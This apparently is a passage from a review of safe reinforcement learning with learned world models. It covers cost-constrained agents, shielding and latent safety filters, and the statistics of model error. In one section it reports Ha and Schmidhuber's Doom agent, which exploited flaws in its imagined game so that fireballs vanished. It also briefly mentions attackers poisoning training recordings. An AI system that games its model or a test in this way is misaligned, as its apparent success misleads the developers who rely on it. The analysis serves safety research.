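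Nightmare Dreamer's tests were narrower than the others. A simulated point robot and a car had to drive in a circle while staying inside a boundary. The agent stayed under its budget with 1 million real steps, while the model-free agents in the comparison had 10 million. Oseni and colleagues report "nearly zero" violations in one place and zero in another. They didn't compare the agent with any other that has a world model.

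### What should the compact state keep?

An agent can practise avoiding a hazard inside its model only if the model's compact state keeps information about that hazard. The evidence on how to ensure this is mixed. Huang and colleagues report that training the network to rebuild the camera image had a large effect on SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost, as did the size of the compact state. SPOWL's world model learns only to predict its own next compact state, the reward, the cost, and the long-term totals of reward and cost, without rebuilding its input. When Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to rebuild the input, safety didn't improve and the reward dropped considerably.

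Different inputs may explain the disagreement. SafeDreamer's main tests used images, in which a hazard is a patch of pixels that the encoder could discard. SPOWL received distance readings, which measure obstacles directly. Predicting cost should also help SPOWL keep information that matters for safety, but only about the hazards that the cost signal covers.

### Tasks that take hundreds of steps

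All these agents imagine only a few steps ahead and rely on learned estimates for everything later. This is a problem when an agent has to move away from its goal to reach it, for instance to get around a long wall. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) splits such tasks between two policies. A high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy moves the robot's joints to reach it.

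ITES checks for danger at both levels. A classifier estimates whether a proposed subgoal is safe, and a penalty discourages subgoals that are safe in themselves but hard to reach safely, such as a spot behind an obstacle. The low-level policy practises in the world model. In each update, the world model simulates a random number of steps towards the subgoal, and the classifier estimates whether the resulting state is safe. Over many updates, these checks cover the whole route. Adding up the estimated danger of every imagined step had made training unstable and less safe, partly because prediction errors accumulated.

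The short subgoals also keep the agent from imagining further ahead than its world model can reliably predict. When Gorbov and colleagues removed the high-level policy, the agent could look only ten steps ahead and became much less safe. They could not extend the horizon because the world model's predictions became inaccurate.

In their longest tasks, an ant-like robot walks through a maze and an arm pushes an object to a target. ITES was compared with SafeDreamer and several model-free agents:

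| Task | Cost ceiling | ITES: success | ITES: final cost | SafeDreamer: success | SafeDreamer: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 in 500 steps | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 in 500 steps | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
| Pushing an object | 25 in 100 steps | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer's low cost in the C-shaped maze is unimpressive because the agent hardly moves, so it rarely gets near a wall. Huang and colleagues themselves point out that standing still is perfectly safe in Safety Gym, where the robot starts away from all obstacles. A cost figure therefore means little unless the reward is reported with it.

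Claims about meeting the cost ceilings need the same care. In the W-shaped maze, ITES stayed under its ceiling while spending over a third of its time in the danger zone near the walls. Gorbov and colleagues say the agent met its ceiling consistently across five training runs, but they report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 in the C-shaped maze. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the runs, at least one run must have exceeded the ceiling of 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 cannot vary that much.

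A more telling comparison is with a hierarchical agent that was penalised for safety costs but had no world model. In the C-shaped maze, ITES succeeded about as often as this agent and incurred 42% less cost. That reduction reflects the combined effect of the classifier and the imagined practice, because the experimenters changed both.

### How many accidents happened during training?

Final cost comes from test episodes after learning has stopped and describes the agent that a customer would receive. Training cost adds up everything that went wrong while the agent was learning. Final cost may be all that matters for a robot that practises in a padded laboratory, but training cost matters just as much for one that learns on a public road.

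SafeDreamer's 94.3% reduction in cost and LAMBDA's success on all six tasks were both measured at the end of training. During training, LAMBDA's average cost per step was similar to that of the model-free agents, except in one crowded task, where it was lower. But LAMBDA took between a fifth and a fiftieth as many steps, so if that average holds over the full runs, it should still have had far fewer violations in total.

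Latyshev and colleagues give both numbers in print, so their comparison is the most useful. They trained every agent for 5 million steps and report the average cost per step. The last column of this table is that average multiplied by the number of steps. They based SPOWL on TD-MPC2, an agent that ignores cost.

| Task | Agent | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost during training |
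|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | about 66,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | about 80,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | about 257,500 |
| Car, reach goals | SPOWL | 31.3 | 1.0 | about 56,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 6.6 | 0 | about 63,500 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 34.8 | 51.2 | about 281,500 |
| Point robot, press buttons | SPOWL | 10.0 | 5.4 | about 134,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0.1 | 0.3 | about 79,500 |
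| | TD-MPC2 | 33.4 | 103.3 | about 609,500 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | about 143,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | about 130,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.9 | 72.6 | about 329,500 |

In the car task, SafeDreamer finished with a cost of zero after about 63,500 unsafe steps during training, and SPOWL finished with a cost of 1 per episode after 56,500. The final costs do not reflect these totals. TD-MPC2 took 281,500 unsafe steps, so attention to cost reduces training accidents by roughly four fifths in this task. In the four-legged robot task, the reduction is closer to three fifths.

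The reduction in training cost is smaller when SPOWL is compared with model-free agents. In the first task, a standard model-free agent with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost ceiling of 25 had a training cost of about 180,500, compared with 66,500 for SPOWL, and earned about half as much reward as SPOWL. With the four-legged robot, another model-free agent had a lower training cost than SPOWL, about 112,000, but it never learned to reach a goal. An agent's training cost, like its final cost, can be low because it does little.

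SafeDreamer's figures come from a rival group, which ran it on distance readings. Gorbov and colleagues give the same SafeDreamer figures for the first two tasks as Latyshev and colleagues do, and the same three researchers worked on both projects, so the two tables shouldn't count as independent evidence. Huang and colleagues, who tested their own agent on images, report almost no safety violations by the end of training and as much reward in the first task as an agent that ignores safety. They say it behaved safely from the start of training, but acknowledge that it learns each task separately and incurs substantial costs each time.

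The six methods differ in what they report and in how the agent knows which states are unsafe:

| Method | How the agent recognises unsafe states | Cost or violations at the end | Cost or violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | A rule from the engineer | Not a main measure | Total violations, as curves |
| LAMBDA | Learned from the cost signal | Below 25 per episode in six tasks | Average per step, similar to model-free agents |
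| SafeDreamer | Learned from the cost signal | 94.3% below LAMBDA | Training curves |
| SPOWL | Learned from the cost signal | In numbers | In numbers |
| Nightmare Dreamer | Learned from the cost signal | Near zero, as curves | Cost curves, without a total |
| ITES | Learned from the cost signal | In numbers | Average per step, as curves |

### Why the agents still need real accidents

Five of the six agents learn to predict cost the same way they learn to predict reward, from recorded steps in which the signal was on or off. Before the first violation, every recorded cost is zero, so a network trained on the record will predict zero cost everywhere. When the agent practises on these predictions, its imagined trajectories may pass straight through a hazard. The penalty weight on cost stays at zero because no imagined trajectory exceeds the cost limit.

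Even after the first violations, the agent's record contains far more safe steps than unsafe ones. Latyshev and colleagues found that, because of this imbalance, SPOWL learned to predict costs slowly and underestimated them over short distances early on. The effect is strongest when the agent needs the predictions most. The researchers note that SPOWL may violate its constraint in the first phase of training, and name this as the problem to solve next.

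The experiments with ITES show how long this phase can last. Gorbov and colleagues started their agent with 30,000 random steps in the real environment. In the C-shaped maze, its classifier could then recognise only 20 to 30% of the dangerous places, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. They trained the classifier on equal shares of safe and unsafe states so that it wouldn't label every state safe. This makes better use of each violation and protects against the forgetting seen in Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent, but the classifier still needs violations to learn from.

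Real accidents can also affect training through the penalty weight, which sets how strongly the agent is discouraged from unsafe behaviour. LAMBDA and the version of SafeDreamer that practises inside its model adjust this weight using predicted cost, the measure of how unsafe the agent's behaviour is. One of SafeDreamer's planning versions uses the actual cost of each episode, and Nightmare Dreamer uses the average actual cost over its last 50 steps. Using actual costs avoids errors from faulty predictions, but the weight then rises only after the agent has done something unsafe.

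Thomas and colleagues' agent avoids part of the problem because it starts with a rule. If the rule says that the humanoid must not fall over, the agent can recognise an imagined fall before a real one has happened. It must still learn which movements lead to a fall, and it began by acting randomly, which is unlikely to keep a humanoid upright for long.

In 2022, As and colleagues suggested the same remedy for LAMBDA. They argued that if the designers built in the link between states and cost, the agent might learn to satisfy its constraint from imagined experience alone, without ever violating it in the real world. They left this as an open question, and their later answer, ActSafe, has to start from policies that are already safe.

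Another way to avoid new accidents is to stop collecting data. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy in imagination from a fixed set of recordings that include costs as well as images, actions and rewards. No car is driven while the policy practises, so its mistakes cause no real accidents. Any accidents that the cost predictor learned from happened earlier, when the recordings were made.

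## Can imagined futures stop an unsafe action before it is taken?

A policy trained in a world model can still propose an unsafe action, so a safety filter has to catch the action before it is taken. Nightmare Dreamer does this by switching to its cautious policy. Safety filters predate learned world models. In the classical version, called a shield, an engineer writes a simplified model of the environment and a formal rule, such as "never enter a red square", and a program works out which actions could break the rule. If the engineer's model is right, the shield provably blocks all of those actions, but a complex environment is hard to describe by hand.

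If the environment is itself a computer program, the shield can look ahead by running it. A robot in a kitchen has no such program. Even with one, checking every sequence of actions takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and more than a million sequences of ten.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, used Dreamer's learned world model instead. They added a classifier that predicts whether a compact state is unsafe. The classifier learns from labels the environment supplies at every real step. An expert therefore still has to define which states are unsafe, but nobody has to describe how the environment works.

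Before each real step, the filter runs this procedure:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines several trajectories that start with this action. The policy chooses the later actions, with some random noise for variety.
3. The classifier checks every imagined state, and a trajectory counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.
4. If the share of unsafe trajectories exceeds a threshold, the filter tries other actions until it finds a safe one. If it finds none, the agent acts at random.

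In one test, a car earned more reward the closer it got to the edge of a cliff, but fell into the sea if it overshot. At each step the controls could stick, which made the car repeat its previous action. The listed settings for this task were 10 imagined trajectories of six steps and a threshold of 0.15, so two unsafe trajectories were enough to reject an action.

When the controls stuck 10% of the time, the filter reduced violations during training from 90 to about 58, averaged over five runs. When they stuck half the time, it reduced them from about 158 to 92. In a grid world with a fixed layout, violations in the final test fell from 2.25 to 0.3 per episode. But when the layout varied, training violations fell only from about 15,300 to 14,000, which was less than the variation between runs.

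Many violations remain because the classifier, like LAMBDA's cost predictor, learns from real violations. The filter also starts late, because an untrained classifier might label every state unsafe, and the filter would then stop the agent from collecting the data that could correct the classifier. He and colleagues therefore left the filter off for the first 60 episodes of the cliff task. In the fixed grid world, agents with a delayed filter earned more reward early in training than agents that had the filter from the start. However, the delay leaves the agent unprotected when it is least skilled.

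### How many imagined trajectories are enough?

Ten trajectories give only a rough estimate of risk. If an action leads to an imagined violation 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will show it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, calculate how many trajectories a filter needs. Let p be the probability of an imagined violation and p̂ the share of violations among m independent trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

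P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for m:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 184.4, so the filter needs 185 trajectories. This number doesn't depend on how long the trajectories are or how complex the environment is, but it grows with the square of the precision, so an estimate within 0.01 takes 18,445 trajectories. An estimate within 0.1 can't reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk, which is a serious shortcoming if the accident would be fatal.

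The calculation covers only sampling error, because p is the probability of a violation inside the world model. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that the road continues beyond the edge of the cliff. All 185 imagined cars drive on safely and the estimated risk is zero, but a real car would fall every time. Sampling more trajectories from the same model would not correct this error.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same two researchers, works out how accurate the model would have to be. The condition uses total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In every state, the distance between the model's prediction and the real distribution of next states must be at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps the filter looks ahead. For an ε of 0.1 and 30 steps, the limit is about 0.003, so a model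 that is wrong by one percentage point about the probability of a single outcome would fail. The filter also needs 738 trajectories instead of 185, because part of the permitted error now has to cover the model's inaccuracy.

Goodall and Belardinelli call this condition strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. For small environments, they calculate how many real attempts would guarantee such a model. In a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, their formula gives about nine million attempts at each action in each square, including the squares next to a hazard. That is a worst-case figure, and a usable model may need far fewer. For agents that see images, they show that Dreamer's training objective lowers an upper bound on the model's error, but they can't say how large the remaining error is.

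### Looking past the end of the imagined trajectory

A filter can also miss a danger that lies beyond its last imagined step. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that looks two squares ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid. The acid is more than two squares away, so the filter allows the step, and the robot then can't get off. Imagining more steps would reveal the acid, but prediction errors accumulate with each one.

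Like LAMBDA, approximate model-based shielding adds a learned estimate of later cost, which lets the filter assess the next 30 steps, or about two seconds of play, from 15 imagined ones. It uses the lower of two such estimates because overestimates make the agent too cautious. The method also has a backup policy, which is trained in the world model to keep cost low and ignores reward.

The filter in the experiments was meant to keep the risk of a violation at or below 10%. It allowed for an error of 9 percentage points in its estimate, so it accepted an action only if at least 99% of 512 imagined trajectories were safe. If six or more were unsafe, the backup policy took over.

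The tests used five Atari games with expert rules for labelling states. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the agent must not get hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a diver on board. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their filter with an unprotected Dreamer agent and with one that had a Lagrangian penalty on cost, the method that LAMBDA and SafeDreamer use. Each agent trained for 10 million steps:

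| Game | Violations: unprotected | Violations: penalty | Violations: filter | Best score: unprotected | Best score: penalty | Best score: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 19,832 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,365 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 97,200 | 117,200 |
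| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 1,940 | 145,550 |

The filter reduced violations by 21% (Enduro) to 97% (Kung Fu Master) compared with no protection. The penalty was much less reliable, and in two games agents with the penalty had more violations than agents with no protection. But each agent was run only once per game, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In Enduro, a model-free agent with no safety measures had 108,000 violations, fewer than any agent in the table.

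As Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, the scores are probably higher because staying safe and scoring points mostly go together in the chosen games. Their earlier experiment, with an older version of Dreamer, is another reason to be cautious about the Seaquest result, because the filter reduced violations from 15,697 to 4,889 but the best score dropped from 11,400 to 7,040.

### States that are already doomed

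Both shields estimate what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy. This can make them intervene too early, because a careful driver may easily escape a situation in which a reckless one would crash. The latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead looks for what Thomas and colleagues call irrecoverable states, where no action can prevent the failure. It adapts Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory.

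Each state s has a margin ℓ(s), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if the failure has already happened. The safety value V is then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A state's value is therefore the smaller of its present margin and the best value the agent can reach next.

Suppose the margin is the distance to a wall in metres, and a crash counts as −1. A fast car is 10 metres from the wall, and even with full braking it will be 3 metres away a moment later and then crash. The crash has a value of −1, so working backwards, the value at 3 metres is min(3, −1) = −1, and the value at 10 metres is min(10, −1) = −1. A slow car at the same distance can stop 4 metres from the wall, so its value is min(10, 4) = 4. Both cars have the same margin now, but the fast one can no longer avoid a crash. The recursion finds the smallest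 margin along the best available future, so many safe moments before a crash can't offset it, as they can when an agent adds up rewards and penalties.

In the latent version, people label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns the margin from these labels. The world model predicts the next state, s′. Once the world model is trained, one network learns the safety value from imagined trajectories, and another learns a backup policy that keeps this value as high as possible. Both networks train without further real experience.

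When the agent acts, the filter predicts only one step ahead. If the predicted state's safety value is above a small threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Approximate model-based shielding needs 512 trajectories of 15 steps, or 7,680 predictions, for each decision. The latent safety filter needs only one prediction because its training already accounted for later steps.

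### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and must steer around an obstacle, a problem for which they could calculate the exact answer. Using camera images and the car's heading, the backup policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states in which one was still avoidable. A version with access to the car's true position succeeded from 246. The filter erred mostly on the side of caution, wrongly classifying 2.1% of all states as unsafe and 0.3% as safe.

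In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one 28-step recording of a failed attempt, the classifier flagged the failure only at the last step, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip and could no longer be kept from falling.

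The arm's ordinary policy was a Dreamer agent that had trained with a penalty for toppling red blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared it with the latent safety filter and with a filter called SQRL, which estimates the risk of a violation and has a threshold that the designer must choose. Each agent made 50 attempts:

| Agent | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
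| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Penalty and SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Penalty and SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Penalty and latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Even after the researchers tried many weightings of reward and penalty, the policy still lifted the block in ways that toppled others. The latent safety filter reduced failures from 18 to 10, which is encouraging, but with 50 attempts the drop could partly be chance. It differed most clearly from the stricter SQRL filter, which prevented slightly fewer failures and kept the arm from finishing most attempts.

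The final test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. A rule that defines a spill would be very hard to write because the robot can't see where the sweets are in the bag, but a person can easily see a spill. The lead researcher labelled 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours by marking the frame in which each spill began. In 1,000 of the recordings the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled the sweets.

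The researchers gave a policy dangerous habits by training it to imitate 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the bag on the inside, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. A second policy, which had learned to lift the bag properly, lost one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 runs without it.

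The same filter worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end and slowed sideways swings, but did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

It also prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a table with a black cloth, but it failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's. These bags are stiffer, and the researchers think that the filter recognised them as bags but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move. Later filters try to detect when the world model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats the model's uncertainty as a hazard, and the filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) becomes more cautious as the model's observed errors grow.

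### What a filter adds to a penalty

A penalty shapes one policy for one task during training, whereas a latent safety filter works with any policy, including a human operator. A developer can therefore replace the policy without teaching safety again. The filter also keeps checking actions after training ends. The two methods work well together. He et al. penalised the agent whenever the filter stepped in, so the policy gradually proposed fewer unsafe actions.

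A filter offers less protection against errors in the world model. In both shielding methods, the policy trains in the same model that the filter uses to check it. If the model wrongly predicts solid ground beyond a cliff, the policy may learn to drive there and the filter will allow it. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, evaluating a policy with a model is more useful when the two are independent. The robot's filter was partly independent because the policies it checked had learned from demonstrations rather than from its world model.

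Filters can also reduce performance. In the cliff task, when the controls rarely stuck, He and colleagues' agent earned an average reward of 8.6 with the filter and 10.8 without it, though neither agent fell off the cliff in the final test. Some loss is unavoidable if the compact state drops a relevant detail, such as whether a cup is full. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, the filter must then treat a safe and an unsafe state alike, so it either lets the robot tip both full and empty cups or stops it from tipping either.

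Nakamura and colleagues' filter intervenes only at the last moment, then steers away from danger as hard as it can, without regard for the task. According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), such sudden changes of control can disrupt what the robot is doing, and newer methods try to smooth them.

A new safety rule also requires new training, because the safety value depends on what counts as a failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores filters that take a description in words as input. A new robot raises a similar problem, since a movement that is safe for one arm may make a longer arm hit the table. *CrossSafe* (2026) addresses this by giving the filter information about the robot's body, and tests one shared filter on five two-armed robots and five tasks.

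### When no safe action is left

A filter can replace an unsafe action only if a safer one exists and the system can find it. The method from He and colleagues falls back on acting at random, which is a poor choice near a cliff. Approximate model-based shielding hands control to a backup policy without checking whether that policy is any safer. Early in training, it may not be safer, because the backup policy, the world model and the cost estimates are all learned from scratch. Goodall and Belardinelli note that this phase has few guarantees, and suggest starting from existing recordings or using a ready-made backup, such as braking in a car.

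Stopping isn't always safe, though. Once the robot has yanked the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out even if the arm freezes. In such a state, the backup policy in a latent safety filter still picks the action with the highest safety value, even if every value is negative. Whether this makes the accident milder depends on what the margin measures. If the margin were based on impact speed, a car that could no longer avoid the wall would brake and hit it more slowly. But the robot's classifier learned only to separate spills from safe states, so its margin didn't directly favour losing one sweet over losing the whole bag.

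## What happens when the imagined world is wrong?

A wrong prediction can cause an accident when it makes an unsafe action look acceptable and somebody or something acts on it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's compact state loses the obstacle's position, the world model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A short delay in carrying out the plan can then leave too little time to stop.

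Errors in a world model lead to accidents in three main ways. They accumulate as the model imagines further ahead, planners favour plans that the errors make look good, and compressing the agent's observations can remove a hazard before the model predicts anything. Attackers can also cause errors, for example by poisoning the recordings the model learns from.

### Small errors add up

Suppose a world model has an independent 1% chance of making a serious error at each step. The chance that a trajectory of n steps contains at least one such error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 14% for 15 steps, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100.

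In practice the errors aren't independent, which often makes matters worse. After one wrong prediction, the next starts from a state that never occurred and that may resemble nothing in the training data. Even tiny errors can add up this way. For example, suppose a car moves one metre per step and the model turns it one degree too far to the left at every step. After 10 steps the imagined car is about 1 metre to the left of the real car. After 20 steps the gap is 3.6 metres, so a plan that keeps the imagined car in its lane could put the real car in the next one.

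MPC limits this drift because each new plan starts from a fresh observation. But Wang and colleagues distinguish the drift inside a prediction from a second effect in the real world, where a wrong action may leave the agent in a worse position for its next decision.

### Planners select flattering errors

The planner in the apple arena compared 128 candidate plans. Suppose each candidate has an independent 2% chance of a flattering error, one that makes the plan look much better than it is. The chance that at least one candidate has such an error is

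1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92

If a model judges 98% of candidate plans correctly but overrates the rest enough for them to beat every correctly judged plan, the planner will still choose an overrated plan 92% of the time. Choosing plans because the model overrates them is called model exploitation. Training a policy on imagined trajectories has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever earned a high imagined reward.

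A more thorough search increases the risk. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) compares its planner with a standard one that evaluates 9,000 imagined trajectories per decision. With that many independent candidates, even a 0.1% chance of an error that makes a trajectory look better than it is would make at least one such error almost certain. The paper's own planner needs only nine trajectories, but it isn't necessarily safer, because it improves a plan by following the gradient of the predicted outcome, which can lead directly to such an error. As a precaution, it restricts actions to a range based on the recorded ones, where the model's predictions should be more reliable.

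### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's work with a version of the shooting game Doom. In early experiments, their agent learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could find these movements more easily because its controller received the world model's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

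Their remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. The world model produces a probability distribution over next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it samples from that distribution. At a temperature of 0.1, the model could not switch from a state without fireballs to one with them, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. At higher temperatures, the fireballs move more erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that depends on an exact sequence of predictions is less likely to work.

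The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 runs of the real game. The table gives the average survival time in steps, with the standard deviation. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps.

| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
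| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The agents with nearly perfect scores in the imagined game survived for less time in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which lasted about 210 steps. A developer who saw only the imagined scores would have chosen the worst agent. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the imagined one.

A practical drawback of this remedy is that the researchers could not tell from the imagined scores that 1.15 was the best temperature. They had to find out in the real game, where a run ends early only if the agent dies.

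### Could a better model rule out exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines this question mathematically. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_real(A) > J_real(B)  and  J_model(B) > J_model(A)

where J is a policy's expected total reward after discounting. In other words, A is better in reality but the model favours B.

The paper proves that if the agent can choose from all possible policies, including those that change over time, a model must rank at least one pair of policies the wrong way round unless it ranks every policy as reality does or rates them all as equal. This means a model can't rate only some good and bad policies as equal without also putting a worse policy ahead of a better one somewhere. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that such a reversal can be avoided.

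The proof doesn't establish that a planner will find the reversed pair or that the difference will matter. Confusing two safe routes that differ by a second is harmless, unlike confusing a bridge with a drop. The paper therefore also considers a relaxed definition with a tolerance, and derives a "safe horizon" within which a model is guaranteed to satisfy it. The guarantee requires a bound on the model's error, which is hard to establish for a neural network that works with images.

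### The stone that compression removed

An encoder can also lose a hazard before the model makes its first prediction. Many encoders learn by rebuilding images, and their success is often measured by the squared error summed over all pixels. The images in the apple arena had 96 by 72 pixels, or 6,912. Suppose a stone on a road covers nine of them, and its brightness differs from the road's by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the stone adds 9 × 0.5² = 2.25 to the error. Making the whole image too bright by 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice, adds 6,912 × 0.02² = 2.76. The slight change in brightness therefore counts as a larger error than the missing stone. If the encoder drops the stone, improving the predictions made from the compact state won't recover it.

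Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which irrelevant backgrounds disrupted world models that learn from images. A predictable background can take up capacity that the model needs for things that affect the agent's decisions. Memory can also cause errors, for instance if the compact state still holds the old position of an object that has moved.

### Accurate predictions and unsafe decisions

Wang and colleagues surveyed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not show that an agent will behave safely. An average error counts all errors of the same size equally, wherever they occur. Misjudging a distant tree's position by a metre may change nothing, while misjudging a cliff edge by 20 centimetres can be fatal. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans count as feasible or which action the agent takes.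 One study they cite found that a model's accuracy one step ahead need not correlate with how well the agent performs.

Even perfect predictions can lead to poor choices if the planner scores them badly. Many planners score a plan by the distance from its predicted final state to the goal, measured in the compact state. Sommer and Schilling prove that two world models can both predict perfectly and still differ on which of two goals is closer. This can happen because stretching the compact state in one direction changes its distances but loses no information.

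They also tested planners in a simulated world of two rooms, where a spot just behind the wall looks close but requires a detour through a doorway. For the standard planner with 9,000 trajectories, they replaced distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. With one world model, success rose from 84% to 100% in the 25-step version of the task and from 13% to 73% in the 100-step version. With another, the change helped in the shorter version but not the longer one, where success was 52% before and 49% after. The planners in these tests failed to reach a goal rather than causing accidents, but a planner could misjudge the distance to safety in the same way.

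Wang and colleagues recommend testing the decisions directly. A developer would give the same candidate plans to the world model and to an independent, accurate simulator or a controlled test site, and then calculate

regret = U(best plan) − U(chosen plan)

where U is the value of a plan according to the independent test. If the best safe plan is worth 9 and the model's choice is worth 4, the regret is 5, however realistic the predicted images look. The developer should also count separately how often the model calls an unsafe plan safe and a safe plan unsafe. This procedure is a proposal and not yet a standard, and it can't reveal errors that the simulator shares with the model.

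### Shorter trajectories and penalties for uncertainty

The simplest defence is to imagine fewer steps. In the example with a 1% error rate, cutting trajectories from 50 steps to 15 raises the share without errors from 60% to 86%. But a short trajectory can end before the accident happens, as with the conveyor belt, and a learned estimate of the danger after that point can also be wrong.

Another defence is to deduct points for uncertainty, as Sim-OPRL does. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from fixed recordings, also penalises imagined trajectories where the world model is uncertain. Suppose such a penalty eliminates nine out of ten flattering errors in the example with 128 candidates. Each candidate's risk of having an error that survives the penalty falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one among the 128 falls from 92% to about 23%. With 9,000 candidates, however, at least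 one would still almost certainly survive, so a planner that searches more candidates needs better uncertainty estimates.

Those uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper introducing COMBO, a later method, found settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to impair performance. Estimates that are right on average may also fail for the plans that matter most, because the planner keeps choosing the plans with the best predicted results.

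Cautious cost estimates have a similar limit. LAMBDA, for example, uses the highest of several predicted costs. This protects the agent if at least one model predicts the accident, but if every model predicts zero cost, the estimate is also zero.

### Discarding what lies beyond the model's knowledge

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues use uncertainty to decide which imagined trajectories an agent should learn from. They added five small networks to a recent version of Dreamer. Each network predicts the encoder's output for the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the measure of uncertainty.

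Uncertainty normally rises with every imagined step, so a single threshold would mostly reject the later steps. The program therefore keeps a running average and standard deviation of the uncertainty at each step. It flags a state whose uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step, and discards a trajectory if it has flagged at least a quarter of the states. A trajectory that only briefly enters unfamiliar states can thus stay in the training data.

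The researchers tested this on a motorway in the driving simulator CARLA, with five training runs per method. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Measure | Dreamer | With the five added networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per episode | 375 | 476 |
| Distance driven | 391 m | 502 m |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 2,449 | 3,064 |
| Average braking | 1.29% | 0.42% |

The new agent drove further and earned more reward, but its crashes were worse by the paper's measure, crash intensity. If that measure is added up over a drive, both agents had about 6 per metre. Either way, the table contains no evidence that better imagined data made the driving safer.

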